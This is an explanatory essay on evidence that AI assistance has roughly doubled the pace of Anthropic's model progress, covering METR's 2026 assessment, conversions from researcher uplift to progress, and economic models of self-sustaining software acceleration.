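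Agents could get around part of this by practising on small models, where a whole project takes days. But Anthropic's supervision experiment suggests that what they learn there about which ideas work may not carry over well to large models.

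## How much faster is AI progress as a result?

By August 2026 Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI R&D and helping with most of the rest. How much sooner the next model arrives as a result depends on how much gains in people's productivity speed up AI progress, and published estimates differ. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thinks the pace of progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, estimates that they would have to work about eight times as fast. In April 2026 Anthropic stated that doubling its pace of progress would take a far larger productivity gain than it had observed.

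### From uplift to progress

All three expect most of the uplift not to carry over into faster AI progress. Amdahl's law and limited compute for experiments account for part of the loss. Researchers also probably tried their best ideas first, so the extra ideas they get to test are worth less.

Kwa borrows a rule of thumb that allows for this by raising the uplift to the power 0.55, with computing power held fixed. Research then doubles in speed when the uplift is about 3.5. Greenblatt's figure corresponds to an exponent of 0.43 and the AI Futures Project's to 0.33, if their conversions take the same form. The table shows the predicted pace of progress for each exponent.

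| Uplift in people's work | Kwa's rule | Greenblatt | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.5× | 1.3× | 1.3× |
| 2.5× | 1.7× | 1.5× | 1.4× |
| 5× | 2.4× | 2× | 1.7× |
| 8× | 3.1× | 2.4× | 2× |
| 12× | 3.9× | 2.9× | 2.3× |

Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as progress. Models improve because researchers find better methods and because companies train them with more computing power. Suppose each source normally contributes half of the progress, and AI speeds up only the search for methods. Methods then have to improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2), which takes an uplift of 7.4 by Kwa's rule. The same rule therefore gives a figure below Greenblatt's or close to the AI Futures Project's, depending on whether "progress" includes larger training runs.

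### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa's own estimate of the uplift is about 2.8, the square root of the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's engineers merge, so it doesn't rely on anyone's impression of their own productivity. METR's *Notes* sum up the conclusion as an uplift above 2 from coding agents alone, and any help with ideas or analysis would add to that.

The estimate barely changes if code is a poorer substitute for thinking than Kwa's model assumes. If the elasticity of substitution between the two were 0.5, instead of 1 as in the model, researchers would spend less of their time coding as it became faster. To merge eight times as much code, they would have to write it about 23 times as fast, because they would spend only 17% of their time on it instead of half. They would spend the freed hours on other work, and their total output would still rise about 2.7-fold.

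At an elasticity of 0.25, they would have to write code about 270 times as fast, which is hard to believe. The eightfold rise is therefore evidence that the two inputs are better substitutes than that, provided the extra code is useful. If only half of today's code is as useful as the old code, the amount of useful code has risen fourfold and the uplift in Kwa's model is 2. Kwa's adjusted uplift of 2.5 corresponds to a rise in useful code of a little over sixfold.

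The timing at least suggests that AI caused the rise in code per engineer. Anthropic reports that it was constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when Claude could work by itself for longer.

### What employees say

Anthropic employees have reported much higher numbers in staff surveys. An earlier system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model, gave a median self-reported uplift of 2x among heavy users and a mean of over 3x, according to the commenter wunan in *wunan's Shortform*. By October 2026, employees who used the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express.

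Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR considers these answers very weak evidence. The answers came from informal Slack polls that people filled in with little effort, and an individual's gain is not the same as the company's. wunan had doubted the earlier figures because developers in METR's trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

A few very high answers can also raise an average like this. If nine employees say 3 and one says 93, the mean is 12. The gap between the median and the mean in the earlier survey suggests that this happened there.

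METR had objected to such surveys before. In February 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, including the risk that they would automate AI R&D. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR said the report's survey had too few participants and questions that were too coarse, and that its framing may have affected the answers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report also relied heavily on evidence Anthropic had not made public.

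METR's other criticism was that the report overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. If people still make all the important decisions but do everything else much faster, a company's models could improve at twice the old pace even though AI hasn't replaced its researchers.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR staff to look for signs of acceleration from inside the company. They worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published it on 5 November. They measured how quickly Anthropic's models were improving and then looked for the cause, so they did not have to estimate progress from uplift.

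Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's description of the data, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, records of algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and about 15 interviews. Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive.

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and covers about 300 models, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

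The index uses *item response theory*, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, then finds the values that best fit the scores. In its usual form the equation is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here *a* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Suppose *a* is 0.1 for two benchmarks, an easy one with a difficulty of 120 and a hard one with a difficulty of 150.

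| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model with capability 130 | 73% | 12% |
| Model with capability 150 | 95% | 50% |

Once models score near the maximum on the easy benchmark, the hard one still separates good models from better ones. A model can also get an index score without taking every test. The drawback is that a point on the index is a statistical unit, so "twice as fast" means twice as many points a year on a scale the equation defines. Few scores link Anthropic's internal benchmarks to Epoch's public ones, so AECI is best suited to comparing Anthropic's models with one another.

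Since October 2025, Anthropic's best score has grown 1.9 times as fast as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) reports a recent trend of about 29 points a year on METR's chart, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025.

Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This range is wider than the confidence interval from fitting a line to the scores because it also allows for doubts about the index itself.

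The result depends partly on scores that Anthropic gave METR for three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newest models. Mowshowitz adds that the public models alone would fit a different pattern, in which scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview in April, and then grew at the old rate.

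METR repeated the analysis with different statistical methods, benchmarks and models. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that almost every version showed a pace about twice the old one. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives the full range as 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace. These descriptions can both be right if the extremes are rare, though a factor of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the finding against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and ended up convinced.

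The investigators also didn't set out to confirm their existing beliefs. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and he now says he was seriously wrong.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic uses far more compute than it did a year ago, but its compute was already growing before October 2025. Steady growth in compute produces steady growth in scores, so compute could explain the acceleration only if its growth had sped up.

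METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and AI's contribution has grown since. According to Rodriguez, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR doesn't think they can explain why it has lasted. The acceleration began around the time Claude became good enough to write code for hours by itself. Researchers told METR that AI had sped up their areas a lot, and one said that the team had found promising directions by giving Claude many ideas at once and seeing which ones worked.

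AI contributes less than METR's headline figure of "twice as fast" suggests. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would now be 1.2 times what it was before. AI therefore makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 / 1.2).

We can run the conversions backwards to see what uplift would produce that.

| Conversion | Uplift needed for 1.7 times the progress |
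|---|---|
| Kwa's rule | 2.5× |
| Greenblatt | 3.3× |
| AI Futures Project | 4.6× |

If half of normal progress comes from larger training runs, the uplift required under Kwa's rule is about 4 instead of 2.5. All of these figures are far below the employees' estimate of 12, which supports METR's decision to discount the polls. Some of the gap may be due to delay, though, because most of the quality of a model that finishes training in October comes from work people did months earlier with weaker assistants. Any uplift from the newest model would hardly show yet.

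The first row almost exactly matches Kwa's own estimate of 2.5. This is encouraging because one calculation starts from code and the other from benchmark scores. But the match is partly luck, since Kwa's figure is for the second quarter and METR's is for October, and either could easily be off by half.

### Is the line really twice as steep?

Rodriguez thinks the best argument against the headline figure comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier Claude models, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. A trend line fitted to the months before and after that jump will therefore overstate the ongoing rate of progress.

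If 8 of the year's 29 points came from the jump, the other 21 would be only 1.4 times the old pace of 15, as Ord estimates. This can be true even if METR is right about compute, because companies don't increase their training runs smoothly. Computing power may grow at the same average rate over several years but arrive in a few big steps.

When Mythos Preview came out, *Over eight months of progress in two* had already asked whether the model was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend. The unreleased models give a partial answer, because a jump alone would have left their scores on a line with the old slope. dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and found that it fitted well if the slope after the jump was also 1.63 times the earlier one. There have been too few models since April to tell how much of the gain to assign to the jump and how much to the slope.

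The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the index is only the part of the evidence that Anthropic didn't redact, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR says the hidden evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Outsiders can't weigh that evidence, but Ord's objection means the published evidence doesn't fully support the headline claim.

METR notes that its estimate could also be too high if the old pace was unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal rate were 20 points a year instead of 15, the same 29 points would be a 1.45-fold acceleration.

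A comparison with other companies supports the same conclusion. Lorica reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or that its earlier models were less tuned to the tests than theirs. Either explanation means that some of the change since October 2025 came from Anthropic's low starting point, and that a leading company would gain less from the same use of AI.

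The index mainly covers tasks whose answers a program can check. Companies can train models directly on such tasks, so the scores may rise faster than the ability to do messier work, where METR found less certain evidence of acceleration. But the index can also miss real progress, because a test of problems with known answers can't measure the ability to solve open ones. METR points out that growth in mathematics scores has hardly sped up, even though AI has begun to settle famous conjectures.

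METR gives two other reasons why it may have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates appear to have risen further in recent months, and AI is taking over more research tasks, which could speed up progress again.

### Did reasoning models cause it?

AI progress had sped up once before, when agents were too weak to have caused it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's public index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years of its data as over the two years before, with a 90% acceleration in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizons also accelerated, by 40%, in October 2024.

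Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several curves to four measures of progress, and three showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit for those three was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models began with a one-off jump and was about two to three times as steep as the other.

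The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, uses this to explain METR's result differently. The 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI, whose models led the field at the time. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their trend also steepened by a factor of about two. This is visible in the public index, without AECI or any internal model. Perhaps Anthropic got the same boost from large-scale reasoning training about a year after OpenAI did.

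The pace of improvement doubled once at each company, at different times. If coding agents had doubled it again on top of reasoning training, one might expect the best models to be improving four times as fast as before 2024, but nostalgebraist sees no sign of that.

METR doubts that a breakthrough could explain such a lasting acceleration. Epoch's finding seriously weakens that argument, because it suggests that reasoning training made the trend steeper as well as causing a jump. A year of faster progress could therefore come from either reasoning training or agents speeding up development. The timing doesn't show which, because Anthropic's agents and its reasoning training may have improved together, since better reasoning is a large part of what lets an agent work for hours.

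METR may have an answer in evidence it couldn't publish, since it saw Anthropic's records of progress in reinforcement learning and in pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. Reasoning training would be a poor explanation for the acceleration if pretraining methods also began to improve faster, but nostalgebraist would have a good case if only reinforcement learning sped up. METR also allows that other causes mattered a great deal in late 2025, which fits an account in which reasoning training started the acceleration and AI assistance later became the main cause. The public evidence for the acceleration is much stronger than the public evidence for the 80% figure.

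### Anthropic's response

METR says much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. METR's staff could still publish their main conclusions freely and say where they relied on redacted material.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on the day of publication that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI is speeding up the company's research, though it is hard to say exactly by how much (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would add to the risks that worry METR.

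That argument is reasonable, since a list of what works in AI research would help competitors, but it also suits a company that sells the models. METR had access, so at least someone without shares in the company has looked at the evidence.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic reaches the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of AI R&D is a plausible cause. Using the fastest earlier rate as the baseline makes the threshold harder to reach, but allowing a forecast to count makes it easier.

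In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. It was less definite in the private version of the same report, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that the company might plausibly exceed 2 overall. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

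Describing an estimate of 1.97 as "less than 2" is accurate but misleading when the uncertainty is far larger than 0.03. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. In the week of METR's report, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to Rodriguez, a later filing said that it had, based on both the current pace and what the company expects from its next models.

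### Evidence from other laboratories

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. OpenAI has published more about its agents' daily work, and Naam complains that Anthropic has released nothing as detailed. But OpenAI's figures on running time and success rates measure how much agents do, and estimating the pace of progress from them requires the same uncertain conversion as before. Google's figure, the share of its code that AI generates, is an even less direct measure of the pace of progress.

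Revenue is another possible sign of acceleration, since customers pay for work that benchmarks may not cover. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, equivalent to growing 81-fold in a year, compared with a longer-term trend of about tenfold a year. But some of that growth came from customers who would otherwise have paid OpenAI, and a company can win customers from a rival without AI as a whole advancing any faster.

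OpenAI's trend is the best test of whether reasoning training or AI assistance explains Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI adopted reasoning training in 2024, so its trend already includes that boost, and its researchers now use agents heavily. If AI assistance is the main cause at Anthropic, OpenAI's trend should have steepened a second time during 2026.

nostalgebraist finds no second change in the public scores. Those scores leave out whatever OpenAI hasn't released, however, and at Anthropic the unreleased models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. An assessment of OpenAI's internal models on the same terms as METR's would show whether the second change is there.

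## Could the acceleration sustain itself?

Even if Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, it may not keep rising. AI might give research one large boost, after which progress stays at the faster rate or slows down again. Or each advance might bring the next one sooner, so that the pace keeps rising without outside help.

To separate these cases, researchers ask what would happen if a company stopped hiring and bought no more chips. If AI alone would still make progress speed up, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this a "self-sustaining acceleration". They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because, as METR (2026) explains, some people use it for any feedback and others only for a process that runs without people.

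Replacing every researcher with AI would not guarantee that the acceleration sustains itself. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an AI agent uses about 500,000 tokens to do the research a human does in a day. If expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's models, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Progress would jump, but these AI researchers would also use up the easy ideas much sooner.

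### The growth law

Most of the literature describes this contest with an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the quality of AI software. Researchers usually measure it as efficiency, so doubling A means getting the same result with half the computation. The left-hand side is how fast A rises. R is research effort, which you can think of as the number of researchers, human or AI, and δ is a constant that sets the scale.

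The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because some researchers try the same ideas or have to wait for one another.

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, an easy improvement that researchers can make only once. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate of A, δ · R^λ / A^β. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate unless research effort increases.

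Suppose λ and β are both 1, and AI makes research effort ten times as large overnight but never increases it again. At first, software improves ten times as fast as before. By the time its efficiency has doubled, it is improving only five times as fast, and once it is ten times as efficient, it is improving at the original rate. The company keeps the better software, but the speedup was temporary.

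The result changes if better software also adds researchers. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that needs half the computation lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on those chips, so R grows in proportion to A. Putting that into the equation gives

growth rate = c · A^(λ−β)

where c is another constant. The larger workforce raises the growth rate by A^λ, and the harder ideas lower it by A^β. Progress therefore speeds up only if λ is greater than β, or in other words if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

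This ratio, r, is the returns to research effort, or the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is 1.5, doubling the effort produces one and a half doublings of the AI workforce, which is more than enough for the next doubling of effort. If r is 0.7, the workforce grows too little to make up for ideas becoming harder to find.

When λ is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The first doubling in the table takes a year.

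| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Second doubling | Fourth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 9.5 months | 6 months | 4.4 years |
| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 16 months | 29 months | 53 years |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient. Software reaches that level in every row of the table, but progress accelerates only in the first. Even there, the acceleration can't last forever, because r has to fall below 1 as software approaches the physical limits of computing.

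### Estimates of r

If software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if efficiency doubles three times while effort doubles twice, r is 1.5. But both quantities are hard to measure.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared the rate of software improvement in different fields of AI with the growth in research inputs, and estimated that r is between 1 and 4. Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) separately estimated r for computer vision, and Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimated it for chess programs.

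Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort in computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The table gives the figures that Tadepalli lists for comparison. The ranges don't all use the same statistical definition.

| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
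|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Various fields of AI | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Most central estimates are above 1, but most ranges include values above and below it. For reinforcement learning, Ho and Whitfill's range runs from 0.38 to 2.71, which allows for anything from acceleration that quickly dies out to very fast, explosive growth.

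A count of papers about language also misses a lot of research that helped, such as the computer vision work that led to "residual connections", a design language models use. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure based on OpenAI's own inputs. Each year from 2022 to 2025, the company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language models' training efficiency roughly tripled. With two-thirds of the weight on compute, these figures imply an r of about 0.96.

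That estimate leaves out the academic research that OpenAI drew on. Academic staff and computing power probably grew more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the measured growth in inputs and raise r. Chan and colleagues argue that the estimate may instead be too high, because companies were adding chips quickly in the same years and some improvements, including the Transformer, bring large gains only in large training runs. With a fixed stock of chips, r could be lower than the historical figures suggest.

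The equation itself may also be unreliable here. Jones designed it for economies that grow by a few percent a year, but here it is applied to a research workforce that grows by orders of magnitude. Taken literally, it implies that enough researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes. It also treats more copies as equivalent to better researchers, although vast numbers of copies of GPT‑2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would probably contribute very little.

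Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from historical data, and they want experiments instead. A company could give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare what they discover. It could also test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, or train old and new designs on the same data to see how much of the progress came from better data. Some of these tests would need training runs as large as those of the leading models, which few organisations can afford.

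The budget experiment seems the most valuable. If a fixed supply of experiment compute limits research in the way a standard economic model implies, all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates fall by a factor of three, to below 1. Whitfill and Wu tried to settle this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) with data from four AI companies, but two versions of their model gave conflicting results.

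### Ten times the pace in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues calculated what Ho and Whitfill's estimates would mean if they held after full automation. Averaging the estimates across the three fields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.4 and each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency.

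Nine doublings would take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76), or about 17 months. By then progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

This calculation covers what happens after AI has taken over all the research, so it isn't a prediction that progress will be ten times as fast by mid-2028. It also assumes that r stays constant and that neither compute nor data limits progress. It is conservative in one respect, because it starts from today's pace, and replacing a few thousand people with millions of AI researchers might make even the first doubling much shorter.

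The λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, though. It implies that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas in Jones's model λ is normally at most 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold pace arrives after about 23 months instead of 17, which is still very fast.

The result depends much more on r. If r were 1.1 and λ were 1, the pace would take about five and a half years to increase tenfold, and software would first have to become roughly 100 billion times as efficient. Software would probably reach a physical limit before then. So an r barely above 1 meets the condition for a software intelligence explosion but would not produce what most people would call an explosion.

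### More tasks, done more cheaply

AI led only about a quarter of Anthropic's research work in August, so a model that assumes full automation from the start can't describe the present. Tadepalli's model does not require this assumption. He also objects to treating many weak researchers as equivalent to one strong researcher. If they were equivalent, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

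He divides research into many tasks, all of which somebody has to do. *Capability*, α, is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency*, ν, is how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing. Both increase as AI technology, A, improves:

α = 1 − A^(−μ)

ν = c · A^η

The share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as A grows but never reaches zero. If μ is 1, each doubling of A halves that share. If η is 1, each doubling of A doubles the amount of AI work a company gets from its chips.

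Progress sustains its own acceleration only if two conditions hold together:

- Efficiency: λη > β
- Capability: λμ > (1 − σ)β

The efficiency condition resembles the earlier requirement that r exceed 1, in that the supply of AI labour has to grow fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Under the capability condition, the share of tasks left to people must also shrink fast enough. How fast depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is zero, research needs every task in fixed proportions, and that share has to shrink quickly. The closer σ is to 1, the more easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another.

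Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to run AI that does the work of another 1,000. AI then becomes able to do nearly every research task, but still needs as much computing power to do the same amount of work. The company's research capacity can't exceed that of 2,000 people, because the AI can do more kinds of task but supplies no more labour in total.

Now suppose AI labour becomes almost free, but AI can do only half of the tasks. The researchers can all move to the other half, and their capacity approaches this limit:

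limit = number of researchers / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

With σ at zero, the limit is 2,000, the same doubling that Amdahl's law allows. With σ at 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the limit is about 5,900. That is a large one-time gain, but research then gets no faster until AI learns more tasks.

To see whether the conditions hold, he compares recent growth in efficiency and capability with growth in research staff. The computing power needed for a given level of AI performance has been falling by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while research staff has grown about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms is 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07, and anything above 1 meets the efficiency condition. For capability, he uses the growth of METR's time horizon and the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, and gets 3.45.

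Both figures are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges.

| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

He warns that the 49% is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose and on the model being right. The figure also includes very mild accelerations. At his central estimate of 1.07, with λ equal to 1, each doubling would take about 96% as long as the last.

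Tadepalli is more confident that efficiency is usually the weaker of the two, as it was in 80% of the simulations. But the data on efficiency also vary the most. His figure pools four estimates. The one he considers most relevant is based on the falling price of running openly available models, and would give a result of 1.36 by itself. Another counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, and would give about 0.1. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

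The capability figure may be too high. Tadepalli counts a task as automated once AI succeeds at it half the time, and relies on an earlier METR finding that the horizon grows equally fast at 50% and 80% reliability. In OpenAI's records from this year, however, the implied 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the implied 50% horizon. Using the 50% growth rate from those records would lower his figure only to about 2.9, but using the 80% rate would lower it to about 0.6, too low to meet the condition. These horizons are rough and come from one company. Still, research may well need AI that succeeds more than half the time, especially where people can't easily spot its failures.

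Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, and including it could make an explosion harder. But the model may undervalue an AI that chose research directions far better than any person, because it would treat that AI only as a more efficient worker on that task.

### How explosive could it get?

Under the growth law, software improves infinitely within a finite time when r is above 1. In the earlier example, where r is 1.5, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into less than five years. Nobody expects that to happen, so it is unclear how far the equation can be trusted.

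In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) attributes part of the problem to treating improvement as continuous. A new model can't help design its successor until it has been built. Ord calls the time for one cycle of this feedback loop the *generation time*.

If each generation of the software takes three months, there are only four in a year. Each can improve the software enormously, but four finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one. The software can still grow faster than any exponential. It can only reach infinity in a finite time if the generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough. Generation times of 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on add up to 4 years. If they shrink more slowly, to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of the original time, the total grows without limit.

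Generation times probably can't shrink towards zero, since a company needs some minimum time to train and test a model. Ord therefore thinks it plausible that progress would accelerate at first, as AI makes each generation shorter. Once generations are as short as they can be, progress would continue at a fast but steady rate, then level off as the software approaches some limit.

Even after the acceleration ended, software could keep improving at a steady rate that left people little time to adapt. If each generation made software 50% better, two generations a year would improve it 2.25-fold, while twelve would improve it about 130-fold. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, which would show whether those times are getting shorter.

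He also shows that the choice of scale can determine whether progress appears to accelerate. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo points, the standard rating for players. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same improvement is also exponential growth in their odds of beating a given opponent. Any claim about AI capabilities in general has the same problem, because nobody has agreed on a natural unit of intelligence.

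Even if a measure of AI ability went to infinity, that might not mean much. A model that never failed at the kind of task METR uses would have an infinite time horizon, but it could still be worse than people at learning from a few examples or coming up with original ideas.

### How near is the threshold?

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure how close the present feedback loop is to sustaining itself. They multiply three quantities around the loop:

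(returns to research effort) × (rise in research effort per point of AI capability) × (points of capability gained from better algorithms) > 1

One estimate measures capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It sets the returns to research effort at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale) adds about 6.5 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if each point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

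They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents arrived. The strength of the whole loop is then 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.59. If people find a way to make algorithms 10% more efficient, the better AI that results eventually contributes another 5.9%, that gain contributes another 3.4%, and so on. Because each gain is smaller than the last, the total levels off at about 24%, more than double the original improvement.

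A loop can therefore speed up progress a great deal while staying below the threshold. The doubled pace at Anthropic is strong evidence that AI research has accelerated, but it doesn't show that the acceleration would continue if the company stopped adding chips and staff.

The gap between 9% and 15% is also small compared with the uncertainty in both numbers. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate that algorithmic efficiency, across all stages of developing a model, improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. That figure alone would raise the returns to research effort to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, which AI would already have passed. But research inputs may be growing faster too. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in inputs would imply lower returns and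 raise the threshold again.

The 9% could be too high, because it relies on engineers' own estimates of how much AI helps them. If they report a fourfold uplift when the true figure is twofold, the gain per point is half as large, about 4.5%. An error of that size would not be surprising, given how far people misjudged their own speed in METR's studies.

In METR's note, Cunningham and Whitfill describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, and the paper finds that the gain per point has been rising. Chan and colleagues also think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. I think the calculation is more useful for identifying what to measure than for deciding whether AI has crossed the threshold.

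Even crossing the threshold might produce only what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". If AI found ways to improve only one stage of training, the other stages would limit the total gain, as Amdahl's law describes. The loop could be strong enough to sustain itself at first, then weaken as those other stages came to make up most of the cost of training.

The acceleration might also remain narrow. AI could become extremely good at improving algorithms, where tests give quick and clear results, without improving nearly as much at running a business or treating patients. For the loop to continue, AI only has to get better at improving AI, so the effects on the rest of the economy could lag far behind.

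Outside the thought experiment, companies keep adding chips. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data, and those help produce better models. This economic loop is slower than the software loop, but the two reinforce each other. Even if the software loop is too weak to sustain itself, the two combined could be self-sustaining.

AI companies could narrow the uncertainty considerably by publishing how fast their algorithms are improving, what share of technical advances comes from AI, and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of spending that goes to running agents.

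## What could slow the loop down?

The returns to research effort, r, account for ideas getting harder to find, but not for shortages of other things research needs, such as chips for experiments, training data and time to train models. Any of these shortages could keep the software loop from sustaining itself even if r is above 1. A shortage of chips or electricity could also slow the wider loop that runs through the economy.

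### Chips for experiments

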